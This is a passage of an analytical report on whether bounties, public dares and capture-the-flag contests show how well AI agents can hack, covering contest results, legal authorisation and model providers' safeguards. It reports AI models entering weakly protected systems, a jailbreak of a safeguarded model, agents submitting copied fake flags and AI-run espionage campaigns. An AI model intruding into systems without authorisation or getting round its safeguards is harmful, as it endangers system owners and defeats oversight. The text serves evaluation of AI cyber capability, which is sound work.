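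The messaging app Telegram ran a contest in 2013 that shows how rules can make an unclaimed prize weak evidence of security. It offered $200,000 in bitcoin to the first person who could read messages passing between two accounts. Contestants could study the encrypted traffic but could not interfere with it the way a real attacker might. Moxie Marlinspike, who later created the rival app Signal, replied in *A Crypto Challenge for the Telegram Developers* (2013). He designed a deliberately terrible system from parts with known weaknesses and posed the same challenge for it. Nobody had won Telegram's contest when it closed in March 2014, but Marlinspike's system would probably have survived too.

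During Telegram's contest, a Russian programmer reported a flaw that could have let whoever controlled Telegram's servers read supposedly private chats. The contest's rules didn't cover that kind of attack. Telegram paid $100,000 for the report anyway, but the official result was still that nobody had broken the encryption.

Rules can also determine whether a successful break-in counts as a win. In July 2018 the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee announced a $100,000 bounty for hacking the Bitfi cryptocurrency wallet, which he called the "world's first unhackable device" (Reisinger, 2018, *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet*). Within weeks researchers had taken control of the device and made it run the video game Doom. Bitfi did not accept this as a win because its terms required extracting coins. Most security specialists thought the device had plainly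 failed, and Bitfi soon stopped calling it unhackable.

If the wallet used BitGo's standard arrangement, Belshe's target was better than the cloud company's in one respect, because he was staking money on a product that clients depend on. But Anthropic's disclosure described models getting into weakly protected systems, and that would remain true even if no one ever broke into the wallet. A hard target would be a fair test of the claim that AI can break into anything, which the disclosure did not make.

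### What can be said for a dare

One advantage of public cash challenges over more careful tests is that a theft of bitcoin is hard to hide. By the time of its disclosure, Anthropic had got in touch with two of the three organisations that Claude models entered, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Coldcard owners found out about their losses within a day, because anyone could see that the coins had moved. Belshe could not have hidden a loss from the people watching his wallet, whereas a company can keep quiet about a stolen database.

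He also could not have refused to pay, because anyone who moved the 100 bitcoin would already have had the prize. Bitfi, by contrast, could argue about whether a hack counted.

The stake was also real. If Belshe had put the chance of a theft at 10%, the expected cost would have been $630,000, not counting any damage to BitGo, whose business is safekeeping. He presumably thought the risk was much lower. At 1%, the expected cost is $63,000, which is cheap for international press coverage. Cryptometer notes that critics saw the dare as mainly a marketing exercise. They may be right about his motive, but he knows far more than they do about how BitGo keeps its keys. His willingness to risk the money is therefore some evidence that BitGo is secure, but hardly any evidence about Claude's ability, since he would have been just as willing if he thought Claude was an excellent hacker but still couldn't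 break into his wallet.

The ledger is also a poor record of anything short of a complete theft. An attacker could obtain one of the three keys, which would be alarming, without changing the balance of 100 bitcoin. The coins could also move without a theft, because BitGo might end the challenge and put its money elsewhere.

### A $250 million proposal with two tracks

A proposal from December 2026 separates the possible meanings of a win more carefully. On 2 December Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told his followers on X to assume that new AI-driven discoveries affected any system using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. Bitcoin uses elliptic curve cryptography for its signatures, and its price fell by as much as 14%, to a low near $50,900. Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that cryptographers thought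 the danger might be overstated.

An engineer known as EV_Trapper responded with a plan for a $250 million challenge, addressed to Cloudflare and seven other technology companies. EconoTimes' *EV_Trapper Proposes $250 Million Bitcoin Cryptography Challenge* (2026) describes two tracks. One would require an AI system to recover a bitcoin private key, and the other would require a quantum computer to break secp256k1, the elliptic curve scheme that bitcoin uses. A quantum computer could in theory do this kind of calculation far faster than an ordinary computer.

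Under this plan, a reader would know whether a win was evidence about AI or about quantum computers. The target is also bitcoin's cryptography rather than one company's custody of its coins, so nobody could attribute a failed attempt to the vigilance of BitGo's staff.

The AI track still needs a rule to exclude stolen keys. An agent that stole a private key from somebody's laptop would have recovered it without showing anything about cryptography. The organisers could prevent this by using a key that nobody possesses, or by requiring the winner to show how the agent derived the key from public information. They would also have to decide what to do if an AI found a mathematical shortcut that broke secp256k1 on an ordinary computer. That would satisfy the AI track while producing the result that the quantum track is meant to detect, and it is close to what Prince warned about.

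This is still only a design, and EconoTimes reports no sign that any of the eight companies had accepted or begun testing. EV_Trapper said that tests of leading models had shown no evidence of private-key recovery, but outsiders usually have limited access to the strongest models.

Both tracks are also all or nothing. A full-strength bitcoin key has 256 bits, and an attacker who could manage 100 of them would look the same as one who could manage none. Project Eleven avoided this by offering one bitcoin for the quantum attack that broke the largest scaled-down key. It paid the prize in April 2026 for a 15-bit key, which has 512 times as many possible values as the previous record. An ordinary computer can try all 32,768 possible keys of that length almost instantly, so a judge has to check that a quantum machine produced the answer. The company is now planning a challenge that combines leading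 AI models with quantum attacks.

A weakened key can also go on the bitcoin ledger itself. *Weak Quantum Bounty Ceremony* (Aronesty, 2026), a May 2026 post to bitcoin's developer mailing list, proposed creating a key in a public ceremony and deliberately limiting it to 160 bits of randomness. If nobody held a copy after the ceremony, nobody could get the key through bribery or theft, so anyone who took the coins would almost certainly have broken it. That would give the owners of full-strength wallets some warning.

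## Who enters, and what capture-the-flag scoreboards show

Nobody knows how many skilled people tried to empty Belshe's wallet. A CTF provides a better record because its scoreboard lists the teams that registered and the tasks each one solved. CTF tasks are also usually new, whereas a model may have been trained on the solutions to old ones. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) cites a test in which agents solved 14.4% of tasks from an existing collection but only 6.3% of fresh tasks in live contests.

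A scoreboard leaves out anyone who didn't enter, and an AI agent's score depends heavily on the people who set up the agent. Two contests from March 2025 illustrate both problems.

### Nineteen tasks out of twenty

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, held the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with the hacking-training company Hack The Box. AI agents competed against human teams for 48 hours for a prize pool of $7,500. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered. The 20 tasks involved breaking ciphers and working out what compiled programs do, and entrants could solve all of them on their own computers. Palisade set the difficulty so that an agent it had built earlier would solve about half.

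The agents did much better than that. Of the seven agents in Palisade's results, four solved 19 tasks, one solved 18 and two solved 14. The best agent, CAI, built by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, finished 20th.

Twentieth place was only one task behind the leaders. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 tasks, so 20th was the highest place open to anyone who missed one. No agent solved the last task, and Anthropic, which entered Claude, writes that only about 14% of the participating human teams did. Without that task, the agents would have been competing with the best human teams on speed, while ten more like it could have put them far lower.

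The published counts differ slightly. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 tasks. Anthropic also counts eight, and ranks Claude 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams. Palisade's list also has an entry from a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most advanced models) in 30th place, but ranks it third among the AI teams. If Palisade's list omits an eighth team that solved 19 tasks and ranked in the twenties, that would explain the whole difference.

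### Who accepted the invitation

Palisade sent 14 invitations, and two of the invited teams entered. It expected startups that sell AI hacking tools to enter for the publicity, but none of the nine it invited accepted, and most didn't reply. One of three invited research teams entered, as did one of two invited frontier laboratories. Alias Robotics, whose agent won, and three individuals got in touch without an invitation.

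Petrov and Volkov suspect that the startups already had customers or had proved themselves in other ways, such as bug bounty rankings. Such companies have little to gain from beating hobbyists and might lose to them. The absence of these companies can only have lowered the best AI score, so that score is a minimum for what agents could do at the time. The average AI score is much harder to interpret because it covers a handful of teams that happened to be interested.

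Not all entrants made a full effort. The Anthropic researcher responsible for Claude was moving into a new apartment and started the model 32 minutes late. Speed broke ties, and Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished first among the AI teams if it had started on time. Claude solved its tasks while he carried boxes, which is good evidence of its autonomy but doesn't suggest careful preparation.

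### The same agent a week later

The second contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse, attracted 8,129 human teams in 2025. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, and two took part, running four agents between them. CAI solved 20 of the 62 tasks and finished 859th. Palisade's best agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions for solving CTF tasks. It solved five of the 62, after solving 19 of 20 tasks a week earlier.

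Petrov and Volkov blame the harness for the drop because it couldn't work with remote machines. About two-thirds of the tasks required this, which left roughly 21 for the agent to attempt. Even if all five successes came from those, the agent solved only 24% of them, compared with 95% the week before. The harness therefore can't explain the whole drop, and the new tasks were probably harder too.

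Anthropic also found that Claude's results depended on its setup. In picoCTF, a contest aimed at high school students, Claude made its slowest progress when a researcher typed the tasks into a chat window. It did far better with access to Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools. In a separate contest about defending networks, Claude never managed to log on to one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium drawn in text. The animation filled the model's working memory, and it lost track of its task. A harness that cut off long output might have prevented this, but the scoreboard would show only the poor result.

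### Paying outsiders to get more from a model

Petrov and Volkov think this sensitivity to setup is a reason to offer more prizes. They propose elicitation bounties, which would pay outsiders to get the best performance they can from AI models. They argue that a single team of testers may stop too early. For example, Meta reported that models passed 5% of its tests on one common type of memory flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised this to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On a set of practice CTF tasks, an earlier study reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o, and Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of work. Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, so a sponsor could add prizes for AI teams without writing new tasks.

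The first contest supports this proposal less than Petrov and Volkov suggest. They present the 19-task scores as showing the power of crowdsourcing, but Palisade's own Claude Code agent also solved 19 and finished one place behind CAI. Palisade could have learned nearly as much by trying a readily available tool itself. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence, because CAI solved four times as many tasks as Palisade's best agent. Without an outside entrant, Palisade would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

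The low price may also be misleading. Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours building CAI's harness and won $750 in the first contest, or about $1.50 an hour, whereas Schneier's codebreaker would have charged $125 an hour. The company was developing a tool that it could use elsewhere, so the prize didn't have to cover the work. A sponsor who needed people to start from nothing might have to pay much more, although one individual solved 19 tasks after only 17 hours of work on an agent.

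### Most of the beaten teams solved nothing

Press coverage focused on how many people the agents had beaten. The Decoder titled its article *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, but wrote more accurately in the text that AI agents "sometimes come out ahead". In AI vs. Humans, CAI finished ahead of 383 registered teams, but 245 of them had solved nothing. Excluding those teams moves CAI from the top 5% to the top 13%. In Cyber Apocalypse, the same exclusion changes Palisade's "top 10%" to the top 21%, by Palisade's own count.

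The table gives the unrounded figures, along with Anthropic's result from picoCTF.

| Agent and contest, March 2025 | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among teams with at least one solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, picoCTF | 297 | top 2.8% | top 4.5% |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20 | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
| Palisade's Claude Code, Cyber Apocalypse | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |

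The fair figure is somewhere between the results from these two denominators. Counting teams that registered but never opened a task overstates the agent's relative performance, because those teams provide no evidence about human ability. But some teams tried hard and failed, and leaving them out makes human teams look better than they were.

The last row also shows how much the results depend on who enters. If Alias Robotics had not entered Cyber Apocalypse, the best AI agent would have finished in the lower half of the teams that solved anything. Journalists could then have written that AI was worse than the typical hacker, even though the same models would have been available to the public.

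The choice of contest matters just as much. Claude's best percentile came from the event for high school students. In April 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in two of the most difficult contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's CTF, and it solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

### An hour of whose time?

Since ranks depend on who enters, Petrov and Volkov also tried to express the agents' ability in hours of human work. They used a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Testers record how long people take on each task, then estimate the AI's 50% time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. For Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov timed participants from when they first downloaded a task's files or started its server to when they submitted the flag. They estimated a horizon of about one hour.

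The paper's claim that agents can "reliably" solve tasks of this length is based on a 50% success rate, which isn't reliable. AISI's 16-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 required 80% success, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show which agents were better.

The estimate also depends on whose times are used. Petrov and Volkov describe the result as an hour of work for a median participant, but they label the times on their chart as coming from the top 1% of human teams. If a top team finishes a task in one hour and an ordinary team needs three, an agent that solves such tasks half the time has a horizon of one hour measured against the top team and three hours measured against the ordinary one. Petrov and Volkov tried different definitions of an expert and found that the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude, though they could still differ several-fold.

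Timing people in an open contest has two further problems. Only teams that solve a task have a completion time, and mostly strong teams solve the hardest tasks, so those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average player. But the clock keeps running while people eat and sleep, which makes tasks look longer. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so "about an hour" is best read as more than a few minutes and less than a day.

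### Rank after three hours, rank at the end

In *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), Alias Robotics later reported that CAI was in 22nd place in Cyber Apocalypse after three hours, when the company switched it off. It had captured 30 of the contest's 77 flags. This is consistent with Palisade's count of 20 tasks out of 62, because some tasks contained more than one flag. While CAI was off, 837 teams overtook it.

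The final rank of 859th is therefore unfair to CAI, since its rivals had days to keep going. Palisade's time horizon estimate is also too low if the calculation counted tasks that CAI never reached as failures.

But 22nd place overstates the agent's ability. After three hours, many people may not have started, and an agent that works on several tasks at once will naturally be ahead. Other contests suggest that such a lead shrinks even if the agent keeps running. In an invitation-only contest at Airbnb in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and rose to fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th, according to Anthropic. Seven hours into an industrial-systems contest run by the security company Dragos, CAI was first among more than 1,200 teams, but it finished sixth. Its developers paused it after 24 hours, but by then it had gone almost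 four hours without scoring.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless conclude that this kind of CTF, a board of separate tasks worth fixed points, is a "solved game" for well-engineered agents. Alias Robotics sells access to the model behind CAI, so it benefits from that conclusion. They also claim that CAI was 20 times faster than human teams, but this seems to rest on the wrong comparison. The figure comes from a contest called NeuroGrid, where CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that another AI team needed over 24 hours to match. CAI captured 41 of 45 flags and won the $50,000 top prize in a field of 155 AI teams.

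### Teams that chose AI

NeuroGrid also had human-only teams, which makes it more useful as evidence than CAI's victory alone. Hack The Box ran it in November 2025 and gave both groups the same 36 tasks. People supervised the AI teams' agents, so the event compared people with AI to people without it. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one task. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams (87) and 46% of the human-only teams (441) solved at least one.

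The report's main finding is that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of the two groups' solve rates for each task and averaged the ratios. This prevents popular tasks from dominating the result, but gives a lot of weight to tasks that few teams solved. For example, if half of each group solves one task, while 10% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human-only teams solve another, the ratios are 1 and 10. They average 5.5, although the AI-assisted teams solved only 18% more tasks per team.

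Other averages from the same contest produce smaller gaps. Among teams that solved at least one task, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

None of them measures uplift, because the teams decided whether to use AI. An AI-assisted team had to connect an agent to the contest platform, which would have put off people who only wanted a quick look. The large prize may also have attracted more committed entrants. Such teams would probably have done better than average even without AI. RAND, a research organisation, avoided this problem in its study by randomly assigning people to groups.

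The gap was smaller among better teams, falling from 3.2 times overall to 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. AI may help weaker players most, or highly ranked teams may all be committed, so differences in effort account for less of the gap. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best human-only team solved all 36 tasks, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. This gap is weaker evidence of the agents' limits than it looks, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If both groups had exactly the same range of ability, the best team would still have been human-only 89% of the time. A better sign of the agents' limits is that there were three tasks that no AI-assisted team solved.

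Accounts conflict on whether AI made teams faster. Hack The Box says that among all teams that solved tasks, AI-assisted ones were 43% faster, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. All three agree that the strongest AI-assisted teams, those in the top 5%, were several times faster, but 5% of 120 teams is only six teams.

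### When the human teams use AI too

These comparisons need human teams that work without AI, and by 2026 open contests could no longer supply them. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, the contest in which Claude finished 297th in 2025. In 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every task. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time before anybody solved a hard task fell to five minutes that year, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. The average solve rate for hard tasks rose from 5–7% to above 18%.

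The organisers can't see which tools people use, so Kearns and colleagues had to infer that AI was responsible. They say the tasks weren't any easier, and that leaked answers usually produce a burst of late solves among weaker teams, whereas these solves came from the top teams as soon as the contest opened. Their case against an influx of stronger players is less convincing. They point out that newcomers improved while returning players were less likely to rise in the rankings, but an influx of stronger newcomers would also push returning players down. Still, it is hard to see how a better intake of students could cut the time to five minutes. Some players also complained to the organisers that their agents had copied fake flags from websites and submitted them, so at least those players were using AI.

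The security firm OtterSec found a similar trend across CTFs, with the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten narrowing at every tier of event (Debono, 2026, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). Debono identifies the release of GPT-5.5 as the turning point, after which models could solve medium-hard tasks at the first attempt. Debono argues that a leaderboard now "increasingly measures token budget rather than skill", meaning that teams can get a better result by paying for more computing. The narrowing alone doesn't prove this, since easier tasks would also narrow the gap, but it fits the picoCTF data. OtterSec has committed $100,000 to find formats that still distinguish between teams.

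*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a blog post by a former member of one of Australia's strongest teams, argues that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly.

An agent that finishes in the middle of a 2026 contest has therefore matched a typical mixture of people and AI, which may be far better than a typical person. It could improve from one year to the next and still fall in the rankings, because its rivals have access to the same model.

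### The latest results

The 2025 scores come from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since replaced several times, and OpenAI's latest models have beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. CAI's 859th place and the one-hour time horizon are therefore not limits on what AI can do today.

Agents have also started to win open contests. At BSidesSF's 2026 CTF, a system built by Veria Labs solved all 52 tasks and finished first among 688 teams. It ran several models on each task at once and passed useful discoveries between them. But Shapira notes that 16 teams reached the maximum score, so the contest's ranking rules decided the winner. The tasks were too easy to show whether the system was better than the other 15 teams.

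In April, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) judged that AI working alone still couldn't solve most tasks at two harder contests, hxp and DEF CON, though it had apparently solved hxp's cryptography tasks the previous December. The assessment predates GPT-5.5, so it may already be out of date. Agents were less impressive at defending a network, which is a different skill. In May, The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reported that an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents finished seventh out of 11 in a defense contest for college students.

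The largest recent data set comes from a contest for company teams that Hack The Box ran from 15 to 20 May 2026, with $38,000 in prizes. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams solved every task, compared with two in 2024. The median solve came 13.8 hours after the start, down from 26.1 hours. The tasks and the entrants also changed over those years, so the improvement can't be attributed to AI alone.

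Teams could register separate accounts for their agents, and 54 did, including 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%). Pogorelec observes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. Hack The Box acknowledges that this pattern doesn't prove the agents made those teams better.

Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, but that figure is a minimum for AI's contribution. The true share could be many times higher, because a player who got the answer from a chatbot and entered it from a personal account would count as human.

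Organisers can restore a human baseline if they can watch the players. EPFL (2026), a Swiss university, brought ten teams to its campus for the final of its LakeCTF and banned language models. Ten teams are far fewer than the thousands in an online contest, but their scores are much more likely to show what people can do without AI.

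## What the law and the model providers allow entrants to do

In a CTF, players attack machines that the organisers own and have invited them to attack. Attacking a company's servers without permission is a crime in most countries, even if the attacker only wants to show that the servers are weak. An entrant who wants help from a leading AI model also needs permission from the company that runs it. Both permissions are much easier to get for a challenge with written rules than for an open dare without them.

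### Authorisation in US and British law

The main law that US prosecutors use against hackers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its most general offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. A first offence normally carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain, which could include trying to win a prize. Victims can also sue.

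The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, and Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* describes how prosecutors then changed their guidance to match. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason. The ruling doesn't help an outsider who breaks into a wallet company, since nobody gave the outsider access.

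Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to try to get into a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so an entrant who fails a challenge can still have broken the law. NCC Group, a security company that campaigns to reform the Act, complains that it bans all unauthorised access whatever the motive.

The British government has accepted part of this complaint. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to write into law a defence for researchers who find and report flaws responsibly. In May 2026 the government included the reform in its National Security Bill. Campaigners called this a turning point, according to The Record, a security news site. But about a week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect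 almost no one* quoted people briefed on the plans who expected the defence to be so narrow that most researchers would be no safer than before. Unless Parliament enacts something broader, a British entrant should assume that they need the owner's permission even if they mean well.

### What "steal it" permits

If a researcher took up Belshe's bitcoin dare at face value, taking the coins would be the easiest part to do legally. An owner can let other people take their property, and under English law a person who honestly believes the owner would consent is not stealing.

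Permission to take the coins doesn't cover breaking into every computer that might lead to them. The public invitation from BitGo's chief executive, Belshe, is reasonable evidence that the company consents to some attempts on its own systems, but he set no scope. If the same servers also protect clients' coins, an entrant could cause serious harm while following the only instruction available. A court might accept the post as authorisation, but a careful entrant would not rely on that.

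BitGo can't give permission on behalf of anyone else. If it rents servers from a cloud company, it may be able to let a researcher test the software it runs there, subject to the cloud company's rules. It can't authorise an attack on the cloud company's own systems, which other customers share, or on the systems of the firms that supply its software. It can let a researcher target an employee's work account, but not the employee's personal email or phone, or the accounts of BitGo's customers.

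These limits rule out some of the most promising ways to break in. The Bybit thieves got in through the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. An entrant who followed the rules could not have done the same, even with Bybit's written permission, because Bybit could not authorize an attack on another company.

### What a safe harbour adds

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time that they should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. A researcher who finds and reports a flaw fits this definition well, even if a bug bounty pays for the report. But it is hard to argue that someone who moves $6 million in bitcoin to a private wallet and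 keeps it did so solely to test security, so the definition fits them poorly.

The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (Krebs on Security, 2022) cites legal experts who say that a defendant can't rely on it in court and that it gives no protection against civil suits. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or foreign governments. A researcher in Manchester who attacks a server in California could face legal action in both countries.

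A safe harbour, the owner's written promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules, fills part of this gap. It usually also declares their work authorised, which matters because offences under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depend on whether access was authorised. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, guidance from a company that runs bug bounties for others, says the statement should be unambiguous because the law is unclear. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises researchers in its bug bounty that it will not sue them or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations of its rules.

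Even a good safe harbour covers only the company that wrote it, so GitHub doesn't share a researcher's identity with other affected companies unless the researcher agrees in writing. It shares non-identifying details of a report only after the other company commits not to take legal action. Belshe did not publicly offer similar protections.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a second standard statement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Its chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it builds on the 2022 policy and the company's existing safe harbour. The statement protects people who test AI systems, including for unintended behaviour that ordinary security rules might not cover, so someone who attacks an AI product in a jailbreak contest might need it. Its name could mislead contestants who use an AI agent to attack a bank, because they need the bank's ordinary safe harbour,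 which should state whether the rules allow automated tools.

### Who can enter or collect

Contest rules also exclude people for reasons unrelated to skill. Microsoft's bug bounty terms, which have long been typical, require entrants to be at least 14 and minors to have a parent's permission. People who work for an organisation must check that it lets them take part, and residents of countries under US sanctions can't enter. The employer rule probably affects the quality of the entrants most, because many of the best people already work for security firms or AI laboratories. Sanctions keep North Korea's state hackers, who carried out the Bybit theft, from collecting a bounty but don't stop them from stealing.

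China's rules have had a larger effect on live exploit contests. Chinese teams won Pwn2Own in 2016 and 2017, then stopped attending in 2018 after officials discouraged them from taking part in foreign contests. A domestic rival, the Tianfu Cup, began that November. Regulations in force since 1 September 2021 added a legal barrier by forbidding people to give undisclosed flaws in network products to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker (Article 9). Article 7 requires makers to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them.

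These rules still let a Chinese researcher tell Apple about a flaw in the iPhone. But winners at Pwn2Own give their exploits to the organiser rather than to the product's maker. If nobody breaks a product at the contest, the reason may be that some of the world's strongest teams were absent. The regulations shouldn't affect ordinary CTF tasks, because the organisers planted those flaws themselves.

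### What the model providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using Claude to find or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation. Customers may do this work on their own systems, with the owner's permission, or within the scope of an authorised bug bounty. A written scope therefore makes an entrant's attack both lawful and an acceptable use of the model. An open dare may not give entrants the authorisation that the law and the policy require.

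Anthropic can warn customers who break the policy, slow down their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Opening another account to get round a ban also violates the policy, as does jailbreaking the model without Anthropic's permission. The policy also forbids access from outside Anthropic's list of supported regions, so two equally skilled teams in the same contest may have access to different models. Breaking a provider's terms carries much less legal risk than breaking into a computer. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), federal prosecutors will decline most cases in which the only offence was to exceed access granted by contract.

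Technical safeguards affect even entrants who have permission, because a model often can't distinguish an authorised test from a crime. Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models (*OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*). Participants in RAND's controlled study also met refusals.

Anthropic handles the problem by selling one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. When Anthropic launched the pair in June, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 would pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So a contestant who reported that Fable 5 couldn't break a target might have been describing the limits of Opus 4.8.

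Anthropic added that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That average includes sessions where people write code or draft letters. If one session in 50 involves offensive security work, the safeguards could trigger in all of those sessions with the average still well below 5%.

Providers also change the safeguards from month to month. US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak had prompted the controls and that a new filter blocked it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic later loosened one restriction. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic lets that model look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it is meant to block the same risky exchanges as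 Fable 5. If one entrant reports using "Fable" in June and another reports using it in October, they may have had quite different tools.

### Getting a less restricted model

Anthropic and OpenAI both let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, describes the terms for Claude, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes those for OpenAI's scheme.

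| Access | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking and confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
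| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Authorised vulnerability research, confirming exploits, security testing |

An individual bug bounty hunter can get Defense Access to Mythos after showing a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This access may be enough for a bounty that pays for a description of a flaw. A live contest or a dare requires a working exploit, and exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which individuals can't get.

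A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates and evidence of recent work. A few friends therefore cannot easily set up a company to qualify. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in two weeks, the entire length of Vercel's sandbox contest, but warns that high demand is slowing its decisions.

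In OpenAI's tests, the level of access greatly affected how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its ordinary safeguards, completed 1.5% of the requests. Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters outside the model, raised the rate only to 2.0%, because the model had also been trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

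OpenAI designed this test to measure refusals on high-risk requests, so the 1.5% doesn't mean Sol turns down nearly all security work. The figure is also a poor guide to Sol's ability. In a separate test of a difficult task, turning flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into full exploits, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. A contestant who asked the public model for something similar might still have got only a refusal.

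Approved users can also end up with the restricted model by mistake. OpenAI notes that requests to GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its newer models, use the standard safeguards if the user leaves out a particular setting. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to turn on the new access after approval. An approved contestant should therefore check that the reduced restrictions were in effect before reporting that the model failed.

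The security researcher Graham Helton compares such schemes to the identity checks that banks must make. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, he observes that researchers can no longer do offensive work from an anonymous account. Giving up anonymity is a reasonable requirement for a professional tester, but some capable people won't do it to enter a contest.

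### Rules that bind only some attackers

Restricted access lowers the chance that entrants use a strong model and setup, which is the second factor in the chain from a capable model to a public win. In the invented tight challenge, this factor was 0.9, and an unclaimed prize lowered a 50% belief in the capability to about 34%. If safeguards cut the factor to 0.2, the same unclaimed prize would lower the belief only to about 47%. The clear terms and trusted judge would hardly matter, because most entrants would be testing a model that refused to help.

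A win with a safeguarded model is more impressive than the same win without safeguards. It shows that the target was within reach of ordinary customers, provided the winner didn't have special access.

Criminals don't need a safe harbour or have to meet contest deadlines. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, lists several cases of attackers using AI in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI, and in August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country.

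A criminal who ignores Anthropic's policy still has to get past its filters, which takes skill, stolen access or a vetted account. An honest tester with Red Team Access may therefore have a better model than most criminals do. The rules leave the largest gap between criminals and honest amateurs, and open challenges appeal mostly to amateurs.

### Open-weight models

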